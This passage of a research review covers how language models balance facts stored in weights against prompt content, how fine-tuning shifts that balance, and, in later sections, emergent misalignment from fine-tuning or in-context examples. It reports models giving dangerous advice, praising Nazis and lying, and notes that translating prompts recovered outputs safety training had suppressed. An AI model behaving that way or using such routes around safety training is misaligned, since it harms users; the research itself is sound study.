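The head's score is the drop in the lead of "Rome" over "Paris" from step 1 to step 3. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probabilities are 0.60 for "Rome" and 0.30 for "Paris" in step 1, and 0.35 and 0.50 in step 3. The lead goes from 0.30 to −0.15, so the head scores 0.45. Jin and colleagues call a head like this, which favours the answer in the text, a context head, and one that favours the stored answer a memory head.

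Multiplying an attention head's output by zero removes the head, which is called pruning, and multiplying it by a number above one strengthens the head. Jin and colleagues pruned the heads that worked against the answer they wanted. Across eight models with up to 13 billion parameters, this raised the share of stored answers from 49.7% to 93.7% when they wanted the stored answer, and the share of answers from the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8% when they wanted that one. Asking a model to use its memory was less reliable, and it cut GPT-2 XL's stored answers from 59.2% to 12.5%.

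Pruning the heads identified from questions about capitals also affected answers about other facts, to varying degrees. In GPT-2 XL, it raised the share of stored answers from 42.2% to 74.4% for official languages, but only from 37.2% to 50.9% in a dataset about countries.

### Heads that change sides

Jin and colleagues suggested that memory heads and context heads have mutually exclusive roles. Li and colleagues tested this in a small Gemma model by changing the kind of conflict. They took the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the false answer after a single false sentence. These are memory heads in the earlier terminology, though Li and colleagues use the opposite labels. After a coherent false passage, removal of two of these heads, one at a time, made the false answer less likely. Removing one of them raised the false answer's probability by 0.13 after the single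 sentence but lowered it by 0.17 after the passage.

This evidence comes from only two heads in one model, but Li and colleagues found the same pattern when they disabled whole attention layers or MLPs. Removing almost any of them made the true answer less likely when the prompt contained no contradiction, and more likely when it contained a coherent false passage. Only six of the 26 attention layers and one of the 26 MLPs made the true answer more likely in every condition when removed.

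The effects of removing attention heads were also not additive. With a coherent false passage, the true answer had a probability of 0.03. Removing the single most helpful head raised it to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24. Removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14, although removing any one of them alone raised the probability.

A theoretical model in the same paper shows how one head can serve both answers. It has two layers with one head each. The second head attends both to the word the prompt supplies and to the subject of the stored fact, and turns each into a candidate answer. The stored answer wins if

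exp(C₁) · C₃ < exp(C₂) · C₄

C₁ and C₂ measure how strongly the head attends to the prompt's word and to the subject. C₃ and C₄ measure how much each then raises the score of its answer. The prompt's answer wins if C₃ · exp(C₁) is greater than C₄ · exp(C₂). If C₁ = 2, C₃ = 1, C₂ = 1.5 and C₄ = 2, the two sides are 7.4 and 9.0, so the stored answer wins. If a different prompt raises C₁ to 2.3, the prompt's side becomes 10.0 and its answer wins, although the head and weights are the same.

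### Running the model twice

The theoretical model also explains why removing two heads can be worse than removing one. The first head lets the second find the word to copy. In an invented example, the second head adds 5 to the score of "Rome" and 1 to the score of "Paris".

- If the experimenter removes only the first head, the second can no longer find "Rome". All its attention goes to the subject, and it adds 4 to "Paris".
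- If the experimenter removes both, neither answer gets anything, and the model loses its reason to prefer "Paris".

Li and colleagues propose a method called Just Run Twice, or JuICE. It first uses four examples to find heads that, when scaled up or down, push the model towards the wanted answer under every kind of conflict. It then runs the model once to save those heads' outputs, and again with scaled copies of the saved outputs added to the same heads, where a negative scale subtracts them. In the example, subtracting the first head's saved output cancels that head's effect, so the second head now adds 4 to "Paris". Subtracting what the second head added in the first run leaves −5 for "Rome" and +3 for "Paris".

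The table shows how often two of the tested models gave the true answer, averaged over the six kinds of fact. "One run" selects heads in a similar way but intervenes in a single pass.

| Model | Intervention | No contradiction | One false sentence | Coherent false passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | None | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| | Pruning, as in Jin and colleagues | 61.2% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
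| | One run | 76.7% | 59.4% | 52.7% |
| | Two runs | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 82.5% | 25.9% | 0.2% |
| | Pruning, as in Jin and colleagues | 80.6% | 82.0% | 54.5% |
| | One run | 80.2% | 74.4% | 71.1% |
| | Two runs | 82.2% | 82.5% | 83.0% |

On Llama 2, pruning does as well as JuICE against a single false sentence, the kind of conflict Jin's group designed pruning for. JuICE does better against coherent passages. Part of this advantage comes from choosing attention heads that help under several kinds of conflict, and comparing one run with two shows how much the second run adds. JuICE can also make the model favor the prompt over its stored facts. On five datasets where the prompt's answer was correct, it raised Llama 2's average accuracy from 34.9% to 66.6%, compared with 51.9% for pruning.

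### Entropy neurons

MLPs may also affect the outcome. Each neuron in an MLP writes to the residual stream in a fixed direction, scaled by its activation. Entropy neurons write mostly in directions that the final matrix maps to nearly zero. They barely change which tokens rank highest, but they change the entropy of the output, or how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible tokens.

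In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) tested whether entropy neurons in a model's last layer restrain copying from the prompt. They studied five models with up to 8 billion parameters, using prompts that state a falsehood and then repeat the sentence up to its last word, as in "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". They replaced the activations of these neurons (12 out of 8,192 in Phi-1.5) with their average values and checked whether the answer changed.

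The answer switched between the stored fact, the false statement and something else in only 0.1% to 1.0% of prompts. In three of the models, this rate was higher than for about 98% or 99% of randomly chosen sets of neurons, so the effect is probably real, but it is tiny. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying. Switches from the stored answer to the false one would be the most relevant evidence. They exceeded the random level only in Phi-1.5 (0.4% against 0.2%) and Mistral 7B (2.2% against 0.6%), and were below it in the other three models. Most of the support for their conclusion comes from prompts where the model had originally given neither answer.

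Forcing the neurons to extreme values had much larger effects. One such setting changed 99.5% of Llama 3 8B's answers but only 1.0% of Phi-1.5's. A change as large as Llama's could just mean that the intervention had broken the model.

### Causes without a known arbiter

If removing a head changes an answer, that head helped cause the answer to that prompt. The pruning and JuICE results show this for a small number of heads, which is stronger evidence than a correlation between a head's activity and the answer. They do not show that the head's function is to recall facts or read documents. In Gemma 2B, pruning heads to strengthen memory also reduced accuracy from 78.1% to 61.2% when no text contradicted the stored fact, so the removed heads were doing other useful work. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how pruning affects a model's other abilities.

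The interventions also don't show how a model chooses between sources, because the experimenter decides in advance which answer the model should give and picks heads and scales accordingly. In the two-layer model of Li and colleagues, each candidate answer gets a score and the model outputs the one with the higher score. No component compares the sources or judges whether the text is credible. Real models may work the same way, with each part of the prompt slightly shifting what the heads attend to. Fouilhé and colleagues found that a preference between the two answers can be read clearly from the residual stream only in the second half of the layers, which is consistent with either a late decision or a gradual accumulation of contributions.

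Plausibility and instructions both change which answer the model gives, so some part of the model must respond to them. Instructions had the largest effect in the Jeripity Venkata experiments, but neither study of attention heads traced how an instruction such as "use your own knowledge" changes the heads' outputs.

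## How does fine-tuning shift the balance between weights and prompt?

Fine-tuning can make a model follow its prompt less often in two ways. It can strengthen the trained answer until it overrides the prompt's answer, or it can weaken the model's ability to use the prompt. Gemini Nano 1 seems to have shown both effects after fine-tuning, sometimes giving a memorised city and sometimes garbling the one in the prompt. A drop in how often a model follows its prompt doesn't show which effect occurred.

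### Bare falsehoods and elaborated ones

The simplest way to study a changed preference is to compare a base model with its instruction-tuned version. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) did this for three small models in *Rewired or Gated?*, using filtered facts from Li and colleagues' study. Some prompts stated that Lionel Messi plays basketball, then repeated the sentence but stopped before the sport. Others described his basketball career over several sentences and ended with a question. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

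| Model | One false sentence, base → tuned | Coherent false passage, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5% → 26.3% | 98.3% → 95.4% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.5% → 22.0% | 100% → 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0% → 36.9% | 99.7% → 99.2% |

Tuning made all three models rely more on their stored facts, although one might expect a model trained to follow requests to follow the user's text more closely. Instruction tuning had a similar effect on PaLM when labels were swapped. Pandere and colleagues consider relying on stored facts the right response to an unsupported falsehood, but they warn that it offers little protection against well-written misinformation and could make a model ignore a brief, correct update.

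But the two kinds of prompt differ in more than coherence. The passage repeats the false answer three to five times and ends with an explicit question, while the short prompt does neither. Both versions of each model also received the same raw text, without the chat formatting that tuned models normally get. A base model continuing a document that calls Messi a basketball player would be expected to write "basketball" again, while the tuned model may treat the same text as a request for the true answer. In that case, tuning changed how the model interprets the task rather than how credible it rates a short statement.

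The larger tuned models that Jeripity Venkata tested usually followed a single false sentence, so the rates in the table are not typical of tuned models in general either. Pandere's prompts are also mostly about athletes and their sports (70% for Llama and Qwen, 61% for Gemma), because the method needed single-token answers.

### The same heads after tuning

Instruction tuning could change which attention heads determine whether the model gives the prompt's answer or the stored one, which Pandere and colleagues call rewiring, or it could change how strongly the existing heads act, which they call gating. To tell these apart, they scored every head by how much a small change in its output would change the lead of the prompt's answer over the stored answer. They then listed the ten highest-scoring heads in the base model and in the tuned model, and divided the number of heads on both lists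 by the number on at least one list. If the lists share nine heads, the overlap is 9/11, or 0.82.

Under criteria set before the test, an overlap above 0.6 counted as gating and one below 0.3 as rewiring. The three models had overlaps between 0.67 and 0.82 on the short prompts and between 0.67 and 1.00 on the passages. Two random lists of ten heads would rarely have an overlap above 0.05.

The connections between components changed more than the heads did. Of each base model's 50 most important connections, 38 remained in the top 50 after tuning in Llama, 35 in Gemma and 28 in Qwen. Pandere and colleagues therefore call only Llama a clear case of gating that leaves the connections intact.

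These heads also affect the answer. Replacing the outputs of the five strongest context heads with average values made the base models follow the short falsehood less often, by 31 percentage points in Llama, 41 in Qwen and 83 in Gemma. In the tuned models, the rate fell by 10, 12 and 34 points, partly because a model that follows the falsehood 22% of the time can drop by at most 22 points. Disabling five random heads from the same half of the network changed the rate by 3 points or less on average.

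This is good evidence that the same heads matter before and after tuning, but it doesn't show what tuning changed. Pandere and colleagues attribute the shift in behaviour to a slight reweighting of the heads towards memory. Their index of each head's role runs from −1 for a pure memory head to +1 for a pure context head, and its average moved by less than 0.05 in every family. In one family it moved slightly towards context, although that model's behaviour moved strongly towards memory. The index is also a ratio, so a head whose output halved would keep the same score.

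The cause may lie earlier in the network. Previous work cited by Pandere and colleagues found that instruction tuning mostly changes the lower and middle layers, while the heads that matter in a conflict are in the upper half. The upper heads could work much as before but receive different information. Pandere and colleagues expect methods developed on base models, such as pruning particular heads, to carry over to tuned ones. The overlap makes this plausible for models of this size.

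### Why reliance on the prompt can rise and then fall

*Context-Parametric Inversion* (Goyal, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tracked how often models followed the prompt during instruction tuning when the prompt contradicted facts stored in their weights. Reliance on the prompt first rose and then fell, while scores on standard benchmarks kept improving. Comparing a model only before and after tuning would miss this peak, and a developer who watched only the benchmarks would keep training past it.

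Their explanation is that instruction-tuning data mixes two kinds of questions. The model can answer some only from the accompanying text. It can answer others from either the text or its weights, because the text repeats what it already knows.

Suppose 30% of the examples require the text. The gradient on the correct answer's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that answer.

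| Stage of tuning | Examples that require the text | Examples the weights can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Early | p = 0.20, so 0.3 × 0.80 = 0.24 | p = 0.70, so 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.21 |
| Late | p = 0.98, so 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006 | p = 0.90, so 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.07 |

Early in fine-tuning, the examples that require the text in the prompt supply just over half of the gradient, and they train the model to read it. Once the model has learned to do so, almost all of the gradient comes from the remaining examples, and training can reduce their loss by strengthening the stored answers. Musat and colleagues found a similar effect, in which a memory that forms early leaves little gradient for the induction head.

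*On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) supports the premise about the data, finding that few instructions depend on earlier text in any of the three instruction-tuning datasets it examines. Marking those instructions with an indicator during training improved performance on tasks that require reading the prompt. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) uses Goyal's explanation to justify a more direct remedy, training on passages that contradict the model's stored facts so that the model must read the passage to answer correctly.

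If this explanation is right, the effect of instruction tuning on factual conflicts depends on the mix of examples and on when training stops. The results for the three models in Pandere's study may therefore reflect their developers' data as much as instruction tuning itself.

### How tuning can erase the use of examples

Fine-tuning can also remove a model's ability to learn from examples, whether the model favours its weights or its prompt. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (Lee, Sohn and Lee, 2026) shows how this can happen in a linear attention layer similar to the one von Oswald and colleagues studied. Pretraining teaches the layer to infer a linear rule from the examples in each prompt. A developer then fine-tunes it on one rule so that it can apply that rule without examples.

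Suppose the rule is y = 2x, the prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (−1, −2), and the new input is 3, so the correct answer is 6. The pretrained layer scores each example by multiplying its x by the new input, which gives 3 and −3. It then multiplies each score by that example's y value, adds the results to get 12, and divides by the three positions in the prompt to output 4. The output would approach 6 with more examples like these. With no examples, the output is 0, the average over all the rules in pretraining.

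Fine-tuning can store the rule in the value matrix, so that each position supplies 2x. But with no examples in the prompt, the new input can attend only to itself. For an input of 3, the matching score is 3 × 3 = 9. This score changes with the input, so it would distort the answer. The layer can be exactly right for every input only if tuning removes the matching and gives every position the same score. It then outputs 6 for an input of 3, with no examples.

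Putting the two examples back in the prompt makes the layer's answer worse, even though they follow the rule it was tuned on. Each position now contributes its own 2x plus its y value. In one of the solutions that Lee and colleagues derive, the contributions are 4, −4 and 6, which average 2. More examples move the output closer to 0, because the inputs are centred on zero.

### Protecting the matching step

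Lee and colleagues propose freezing the query and key matrices and tuning only the value matrix. The matching then survives, but the layer can store only part of the rule. For inputs with d numbers, the stored part is 1/(d + 4) of the full rule, or one ninth when d = 5. After many examples, the layer applies

(1/9) × trained rule + w × rule in the examples

where w is the weight on the examples' answers. With w = 1, the layer applies 10/9 of the correct rule when the examples show the trained rule. If they show the reverse (y = −2x instead of y = 2x), it applies 8/9 of the reversed rule. The reversed rule is the regression counterpart of swapped labels, and here the examples almost completely override the tuning.

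A developer could remove the small overshoot on the trained rule by also tuning on prompts that contain examples of it. This extra few-shot loss lowers w to 8/9, so the two parts add up to exactly the trained rule. But for the reversed rule they add up to 1/9 − 8/9 = −7/9, which is only 7/9 of what the examples show. The extra loss therefore improves the layer on the trained task but makes it worse at learning other tasks from the prompt.

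The formulas give the following squared errors for the setting from Lee and colleagues' experiments, where noise makes 0.10 the lowest possible error. "Many" means the limit of infinitely many examples.

| Parameters tuned | Trained rule, no examples | Trained rule, many examples | Reversed rule, many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| All attention parameters | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
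| Value matrix | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Value matrix, with few-shot loss | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Linear attention models trained with 20 examples per prompt followed the predicted error curves. But these models have only one layer and no softmax or MLPs, so a full language model might store the new rule somewhere that doesn't interfere with matching.

Lee and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on 1,000 humanities questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The fine-tuning prompts contained no examples except where the table lists a few-shot loss.

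| Matrices tuned | Humanities, no examples | Humanities, 7 examples | STEM, no examples | STEM, 7 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 70.1% | 70.7% | 71.8% |
| Query, key and value | 69.3% | 66.1% | 68.3% | 66.7% |
| Key | 66.4% | 69.1% | 70.8% | 74.1% |
| Value | 70.2% | 67.8% | 65.2% | 71.4% |
| Value, with few-shot loss | 69.6% | 68.4% | 52.3% | 65.3% |

Before tuning, including seven examples in the prompt raised the humanities score by 6.5 points. After all three matrices were tuned, the examples lowered it by 3.2 points, as the theory predicts. Tuning only the value matrix reduced the seven-example scores less, but examples still lowered the humanities score. Training with the few-shot loss reduced accuracy on STEM questions, particularly without examples, where it fell by 18 points.

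The result for the key matrix fits the theory less well. Tuning it should interfere with matching, but the seven-example scores held up better than they did after value tuning. The gain without examples was smaller than with value tuning. These differences are uncertain because the 1,000 test questions are split across four MMLU categories, and with 250 questions in each, a score near 70% has a standard error of about 3 points. The errors in the paper are much smaller because they come from repeating the same questions. Lee and colleagues treat the language-model results as illustrative.

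### Measuring whether the examples still teach anything

MMLU is an imperfect test of in-context learning, because a model can answer its questions from memory and may use the examples only for their format. In *Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough*, He and Hu (2026) used a task that requires the examples. Each prompt shows items sorted into two categories with arbitrary labels, such as A and B. They tested the model with the original labels and with the labels swapped, scoring both against the original labels. The gap in accuracy shows how much the model uses the pairing of items and labels.

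Llama 2 7B scored 66.9% with matching labels and 36.3% with swapped ones, a gap of 30.6 points. He and Hu then trained copies of it on the same instruction data for 5,000 steps:

| Condition | Gap, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 30.6 | 23.1 to 37.9 |
| Attention matrices frozen | 30.2 | 23.5 to 37.1 |
| MLPs frozen | 27.5 | 20.6 to 34.6 |
| Nothing frozen | 18.8 | 11.5 to 26.0 |
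| Nothing frozen, extra attention term | 35.2 | 29.2 to 41.3 |

Ordinary tuning reduced the gap by more than a third, and freezing either kind of component seemed to prevent most of that reduction. However, the intervals overlap, and each result comes from a single training run. Even after ordinary tuning, the gap was clearly above zero, so the model could still learn an arbitrary mapping from its prompt.

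The last condition tests whether attention can serve as a measure of in-context learning that takes little compute. He and Hu measured how much the attention pattern at the last position changes when the labels no longer match the examples, and added a training term that rewards larger changes. The measure rose from 0.516 to 1.413. Its maximum, the square root of 2 (about 1.414), is possible only if every head puts all its attention on one token, and on a different token once the labels change.

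On a separate question-answering test, correct examples still helped no more than mismatched ones, and MMLU accuracy fell from 37.1% early in training to 27.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The heads had become sharply focused on unhelpful tokens. After tuning, the token with the most attention was a label 26% of the time, down from 58%, and was otherwise mostly punctuation, formatting or the text of the examples. A head can maximise the measure by switching between two commas, even though neither helps predict the answer.

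That argument is sound, but the behavioural evidence for it is weaker than He and Hu suggest. The gap on the question-answering test was also close to zero in the three other conditions (0.5 to 3.5 points), so a loss could hardly have shown up there. On the arbitrary-label task, where learning was detectable, the model with the inflated attention measure had the largest gap of all. The drop on MMLU was measured in a single run on 240 questions. A different method, run with three random seeds, had MMLU scores ranging from 31.3% to 42.9%.

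### Training with examples in the prompt

If tuning without examples makes a model use them less effectively, an obvious remedy is to include examples in the training prompts. Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) found in *Contrast Matters* that the outcome depends on how closely those examples resemble the item the model has to answer. In their main experiments, they trained four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to translate English into Lithuanian, Tamil, Hindi and German. They used two test sets per language, which gave 32 combinations of model, language and test set. Each training prompt contained up to five solved translations, and each test prompt contained five.

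The models fine-tuned with randomly chosen examples gained almost nothing from a closely related example at test time. When the prompt contained a close match, they performed worse than models fine-tuned without examples. This is probably because random examples rarely help with the target sentence, so training teaches the model to disregard examples in the prompt.

Choosing the most similar examples for every training prompt caused the opposite problem. The models used close matches well but translated less accurately when the prompt contained none, and they became more likely to copy from examples, relevant or not. The small Omniglot models responded similarly to their training data.

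Malu and colleagues therefore mixed random and similar examples. If 40% of the prompts contain related examples, half of those contain the most similar ones available, and the other half contain one similar example among random ones, which teaches the model to pick out the relevant example. The remaining 60% contain only random examples. In some prompts they also replaced an example with a paraphrase of the target sentence and its correct translation. Models trained on this mixture were among the best at every level of similarity, and the approach also worked for writing database queries and for converting requests in several languages into a formal representation.

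To test for indiscriminate copying, the researchers put a paraphrase of the target sentence in the prompt and shuffled the translations among the examples. A model that matches by meaning should output the translation now paired with the paraphrase, even though it is wrong, while a model that copies without matching might output any of the others. Models trained only on similar examples output these other translations more often.

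The advantage with very close matches comes partly from practice, since training, like one of the test conditions, gave the model a paraphrase of the target with its correct answer. When Malu and colleagues left the paraphrases out of training, accuracy on close matches fell. Their score for in-weights learning is also hard to interpret, because it measures how similar a model's output is with random examples and with none. A model whose output is unaffected by the examples in its prompt therefore scores highly even if it translates badly.

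### A lost ability or a different reading of the prompt

A model whose few-shot accuracy on a task drops after fine-tuning may still be able to do the task. Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2023) argue in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* that a model implicitly infers which task a prompt presents, and that fine-tuning biases this inference towards the tasks in the tuning data. Accuracy may therefore drop because the model infers the wrong task from the prompt.

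Suppose a base model can treat a prompt as a pattern to continue or as a question to answer, with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the pattern. Suppose also that when it treats the prompt as a pattern, it continues it correctly 90% of the time.

| Model and prompt | Odds, pattern to question | Chance of reading it as a pattern | Correct continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4 : 1 | 80% | 72% |
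| Tuned model, familiar kind of prompt | 4 : 20 | 17% | 15% |
| Tuned model, unfamiliar kind of prompt | 4 : 2 | 67% | 60% |

The model's accuracy falls from 72% to 15%, even though its skill at continuing patterns is 90% in every row. If the explanation is right, making the prompt look less like the tuning data should restore much of the lost accuracy.

Kotha and colleagues used a technique they call conjugate prompting, which changes the prompt so that the task no longer resembles the tuning tasks. In a regression experiment, they multiplied the examples' answers by a constant, then divided the model's prediction by the same constant. For language models, whose tuning data is mostly English, they translated the prompt into another language. Translation recovered some of the in-context learning that instruction tuning had suppressed, and some harmful outputs that safety training had suppressed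 in ChatGPT.

This recovery is hard to explain if tuning erased the ability, because translating a prompt doesn't change the weights. But the recovery was partial, and the remaining loss could be real damage or a bias that translation doesn't remove.

The linear attention model of Lee and colleagues illustrates real damage. Once tuning has removed the matching step, rewording the prompt can't restore it, and more examples push the answer further from the truth. If tuning has only shifted which task the model infers, more examples should help, because each is further evidence that the prompt presents a pattern. The overlap in heads that Pandere and colleagues found fits a shifted inference, as does the gap that remained after ordinary tuning in He and Hu's experiment. The Qwen model whose humanities score fell when it was given seven examples looks more like damage, but nobody has reported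 whether seventy examples would have raised the score again.

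## Do the same examples teach the same lesson in the prompt and in fine-tuning?

A developer can put facts or worked examples in the prompt or fine-tune a model on them. For any single query, some change in the weights would have the same effect as the prompt, but fine-tuning on the same text won't necessarily produce that change. The prompted model and the fine-tuned model can both reproduce the examples and still give different answers to questions the examples leave open.

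### Rules and resemblance

Suppose a model learns nonsense names for coloured shapes:

- A red circle is a "dax".
- A red square is a "dax".
- A blue square is a "wug".

The test item is a blue circle. Colour alone accounts for all three names, so a learner that finds the simplest rule answers "wug". A learner that compares whole items should answer "dax" and "wug" about half the time each, because the blue circle shares its shape with a "dax" and its colour with a "wug". The first kind of generalisation is rule-based, and the second is similarity-based, which researchers call exemplar-based.

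In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan and colleagues ran this test on small transformers, with pairs of vectors in place of colours and shapes. To test the weights, they trained a model on the three combinations with fixed labels and put only irrelevant examples in its prompts. It followed the rule completely on the held-out combination. To test the prompt, they trained a model on sequences whose labels changed every time, then showed it the three combinations as examples. This model split its answers for the held-out combination evenly between the two labels. It rarely chose a third label that was also in the prompt, so it wasn't choosing at random among the labels it had seen there.

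The two models also differed in their training. During training, the model that learned from its prompt had always seen the query's class among the examples, so it had never needed to judge a new combination. After training on sequences that required the rule, it applied rules to new examples in its prompt too. Training can therefore change the default tendency to generalise by similarity.

Pretraining on text seems to change it. Chan and colleagues gave a 70-billion-parameter language model colour and shape words with nonsense labels. When neither feature was more informative, the model preferred colour. When one feature predicted the label, the model shifted partly towards that feature, whether it was colour or shape. A 7-billion-parameter model shifted less, and a 1-billion-parameter model hardly at all. The researchers did not test what language models generalise from their weights, which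 would have meant controlling the training data and retraining.

### Reversed facts and simple inferences

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in one language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. They wrote facts that could not have been in the model's pretraining data, then either fine-tuned the model on them or put them in its prompt. The test questions required the model to infer something the text did not state.

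| Training text | Test | After fine-tuning | With the text in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented celebrities, name before description | Give the name for a description | Near zero | Nearly perfect |
| 100 comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" | Reverse the comparison | Weaker | Noticeably better |
| 69 pairs of premises about nonsense things | Draw the conclusion | Above chance | Much better |
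| Articles on an invented hierarchy of 110 categories | Reverse facts and combine them | Above chance on reversals | Better |
| The same articles, giving only a category's parent | Infer the category's properties | Poor | Barely better |

A likely reason fine-tuning does worse on reversals is that next-token training on the sentence about femp teaches the model to predict "glon" from "femp", but not "femp" from "glon". When the sentence is in the prompt, the model can use attention to retrieve it from either word.

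But the near-zero score for celebrities overstates the difference. Each question had four possible names, so random guessing would score about 25%. The training data also included a second group of celebrities whose names sometimes came after their descriptions, and the fine-tuned model always favored names it had seen in that position. Its score therefore reflects a learned bias toward the wrong names as well as a failure to infer the right ones.

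Fine-tuning did better on the hierarchy, where other facts could support the reversed fact. If the model is trained on a sentence stating that birds include eagles, a separate sentence stating that eagles have wings can also help it infer that eagles are birds.

Lampinen and colleagues then used the prompt to improve the fine-tuning data. They asked a model to rephrase and reverse each sentence. They also gave it one document along with the whole training set and asked it to write out what followed from the two together. Fine-tuning on the original text plus these inferences brought large gains and in many cases beat putting the original text in the prompt. The original facts already imply these inferences, but training on them means the model no longer has to work them out when someone asks.

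The study used only one model, and nonsense words may have made the facts harder to use in a prompt. For the largest sets, the prompts also contained only an eighth of the documents, because longer prompts caused interference.

These results don't contradict those of Chan and colleagues, even though models generalised more neatly from their weights in that study and from the prompt in this one. Identifying the feature that determines a label is a different task from drawing a conclusion from a sentence. Gemini had also learned in pretraining how to reason about text in its prompt, which the small transformers had no chance to do.

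### When bad advice spreads

The examples can also teach bad behavior. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on bad answers in one narrow area starts to behave badly on unrelated questions. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. It gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the prompt resembled a coding task.

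That difference suggests that the misconduct spreads more to some questions than to others. Li, Dai and colleagues tested this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), using 822 questions that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's activations for each question were from its average activations for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, another model scored how evil the answers were. Questions closer to the training average got more evil answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil score across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The untuned models showed almost no such relationship.

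The relationship may be looser for individual questions, since Li and colleagues appear to have averaged the scores over groups of up to 20. They also chose the layer with the strongest correlation, and the scoring model agreed only moderately with human ratings (a correlation of 0.60). But *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that activations recorded before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned a model's answers would be afterwards.

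The format of the data mattered as well as its content. In one test, Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer functions that returned the same advice. Format changes like this reduced the misalignment rate by an average of 52.5%.

Li and colleagues gave a model an evil persona through a system prompt, a message that a developer places before the conversation, and found no relationship between distance and bad behaviour. They take this as evidence that fine-tuning doesn't simply switch the model to an evil persona. However, an instruction to be evil applies to every question, whereas it is unclear how far a model should generalise from examples of bad medical advice. A fair comparison would put the fine-tuning examples in the prompt.

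### The same bad answers in a prompt

*Emergent misalignment via in-context learning*, by Afonin and colleagues (2026), reports that narrow harmful examples in a prompt can cause the same spread. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* that Afonin's group explains the effect as a conflict between safety and following the context, and that the group found a stronger effect when it told a model to prioritise the context.

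Liu and colleagues tested whether harmful text is enough by itself. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview eight answers containing reckless advice about either finance or extreme sports, and presented them as demonstrations or as documents. The demonstrations paired each answer with a user's question and ended with a space for the next answer. The documents contained the same answers word for word as snippets to consult, without the users' questions. Gemini then answered 64 questions, most of them unrelated to either topic, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged its responses.

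With the financial answers, 30.6% of responses were misaligned after demonstrations and 0.6% after documents. With the sports answers, the figures were 32.3% and 0.8%. The gap appeared in all ten sets of examples drawn for each topic, and human raters who didn't know which condition each response came from found about the same difference. The gap also remained on a stricter set of 35 questions unrelated to money, danger, medicine or crime. When a user asked about loneliness after moving abroad, Gemini advised cutting off all friends and family at home.

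Demonstrations differ from documents in several respects, so the researchers varied these one at a time, using a single set of eight financial answers:

| How the prompt presents the answers | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0% |
| Questions and answers, labelled as negative examples | 0% |
| Questions and answers, labelled as case reports | 0.8% |
| A log of an assistant's answers | 3.9% |
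| The same log, with an instruction to continue in its style | 52.3% |
| Documents, with the same instruction | 68.0% |

The question-and-answer layout made almost no difference unless the prompt presented the answers as behaviour to continue. Gemini gave no misaligned responses when the documents contained safe advice, so the instruction alone didn't cause misconduct.

The last two rows may show little more than ordinary instruction-following, though, and Liu and colleagues accept that explanation as possible. Gemini was told to copy the "attitude" and "decision rule" in the text, and a description of a reckless persona, with no examples, produced 68.8%. The plain demonstrations contain no such instruction, so they are better evidence that a model can generalise misconduct from examples.

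### Models that resist, and longer prompts

The effect varied widely between models. Grok 4.1 gave misaligned responses 10.9% of the time after financial demonstrations and never after documents. When prompted to continue a pattern, it did so in 35.2% of responses if the bad financial answers appeared as its own earlier replies, but in only 1.0% if they appeared as the output of a software tool. Gemini's rates were 52.4% and 44.8%, respectively.

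GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned responses, but Liu and colleagues collected only 32 responses per condition from each model. In a larger test, 6.2% of Kimi K2.5's responses were misaligned after demonstrations of false beliefs. If responses are independent, a model with that rate would give no misaligned responses in a sample of 32 about one time in eight, so the small test can rule out a large effect but not a modest one.

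More examples did not strengthen the effect. Gemini's rate was about 40% with two, four or eight financial examples, 27.4% with 16 and 7.8% with 64, as refusals became more common. With swapped labels, by contrast, more examples strengthen the effect, which is also what an attacker hopes for when filling a long prompt with harmful examples. This test used only one set of examples, so the decline could also come from the particular examples added.

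Results for Qwen2.5 32B Instruct allow a rough comparison of prompting and fine-tuning. The model gave no misaligned responses after eight demonstrations of bad financial advice in its prompt, but it became misaligned when Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on bad medical advice from the same collection. A model can evidently stay aligned after seeing bad examples in its prompt and still become misaligned when trained on similar ones. But the topics, test questions and number of examples all differed. A proper test would use the same model, examples and questions for both methods, and increase the number of examples in each until misaligned responses appeared or the context window was full.

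### A prompt that limits what fine-tuning stores

A prompt that is present during fine-tuning can also affect what a model learns in its weights. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, used this to keep unwanted behaviour out of a model. They gave each training example a system prompt asking for the unwanted behaviour, fine-tuned as usual, and removed the system prompt before testing.

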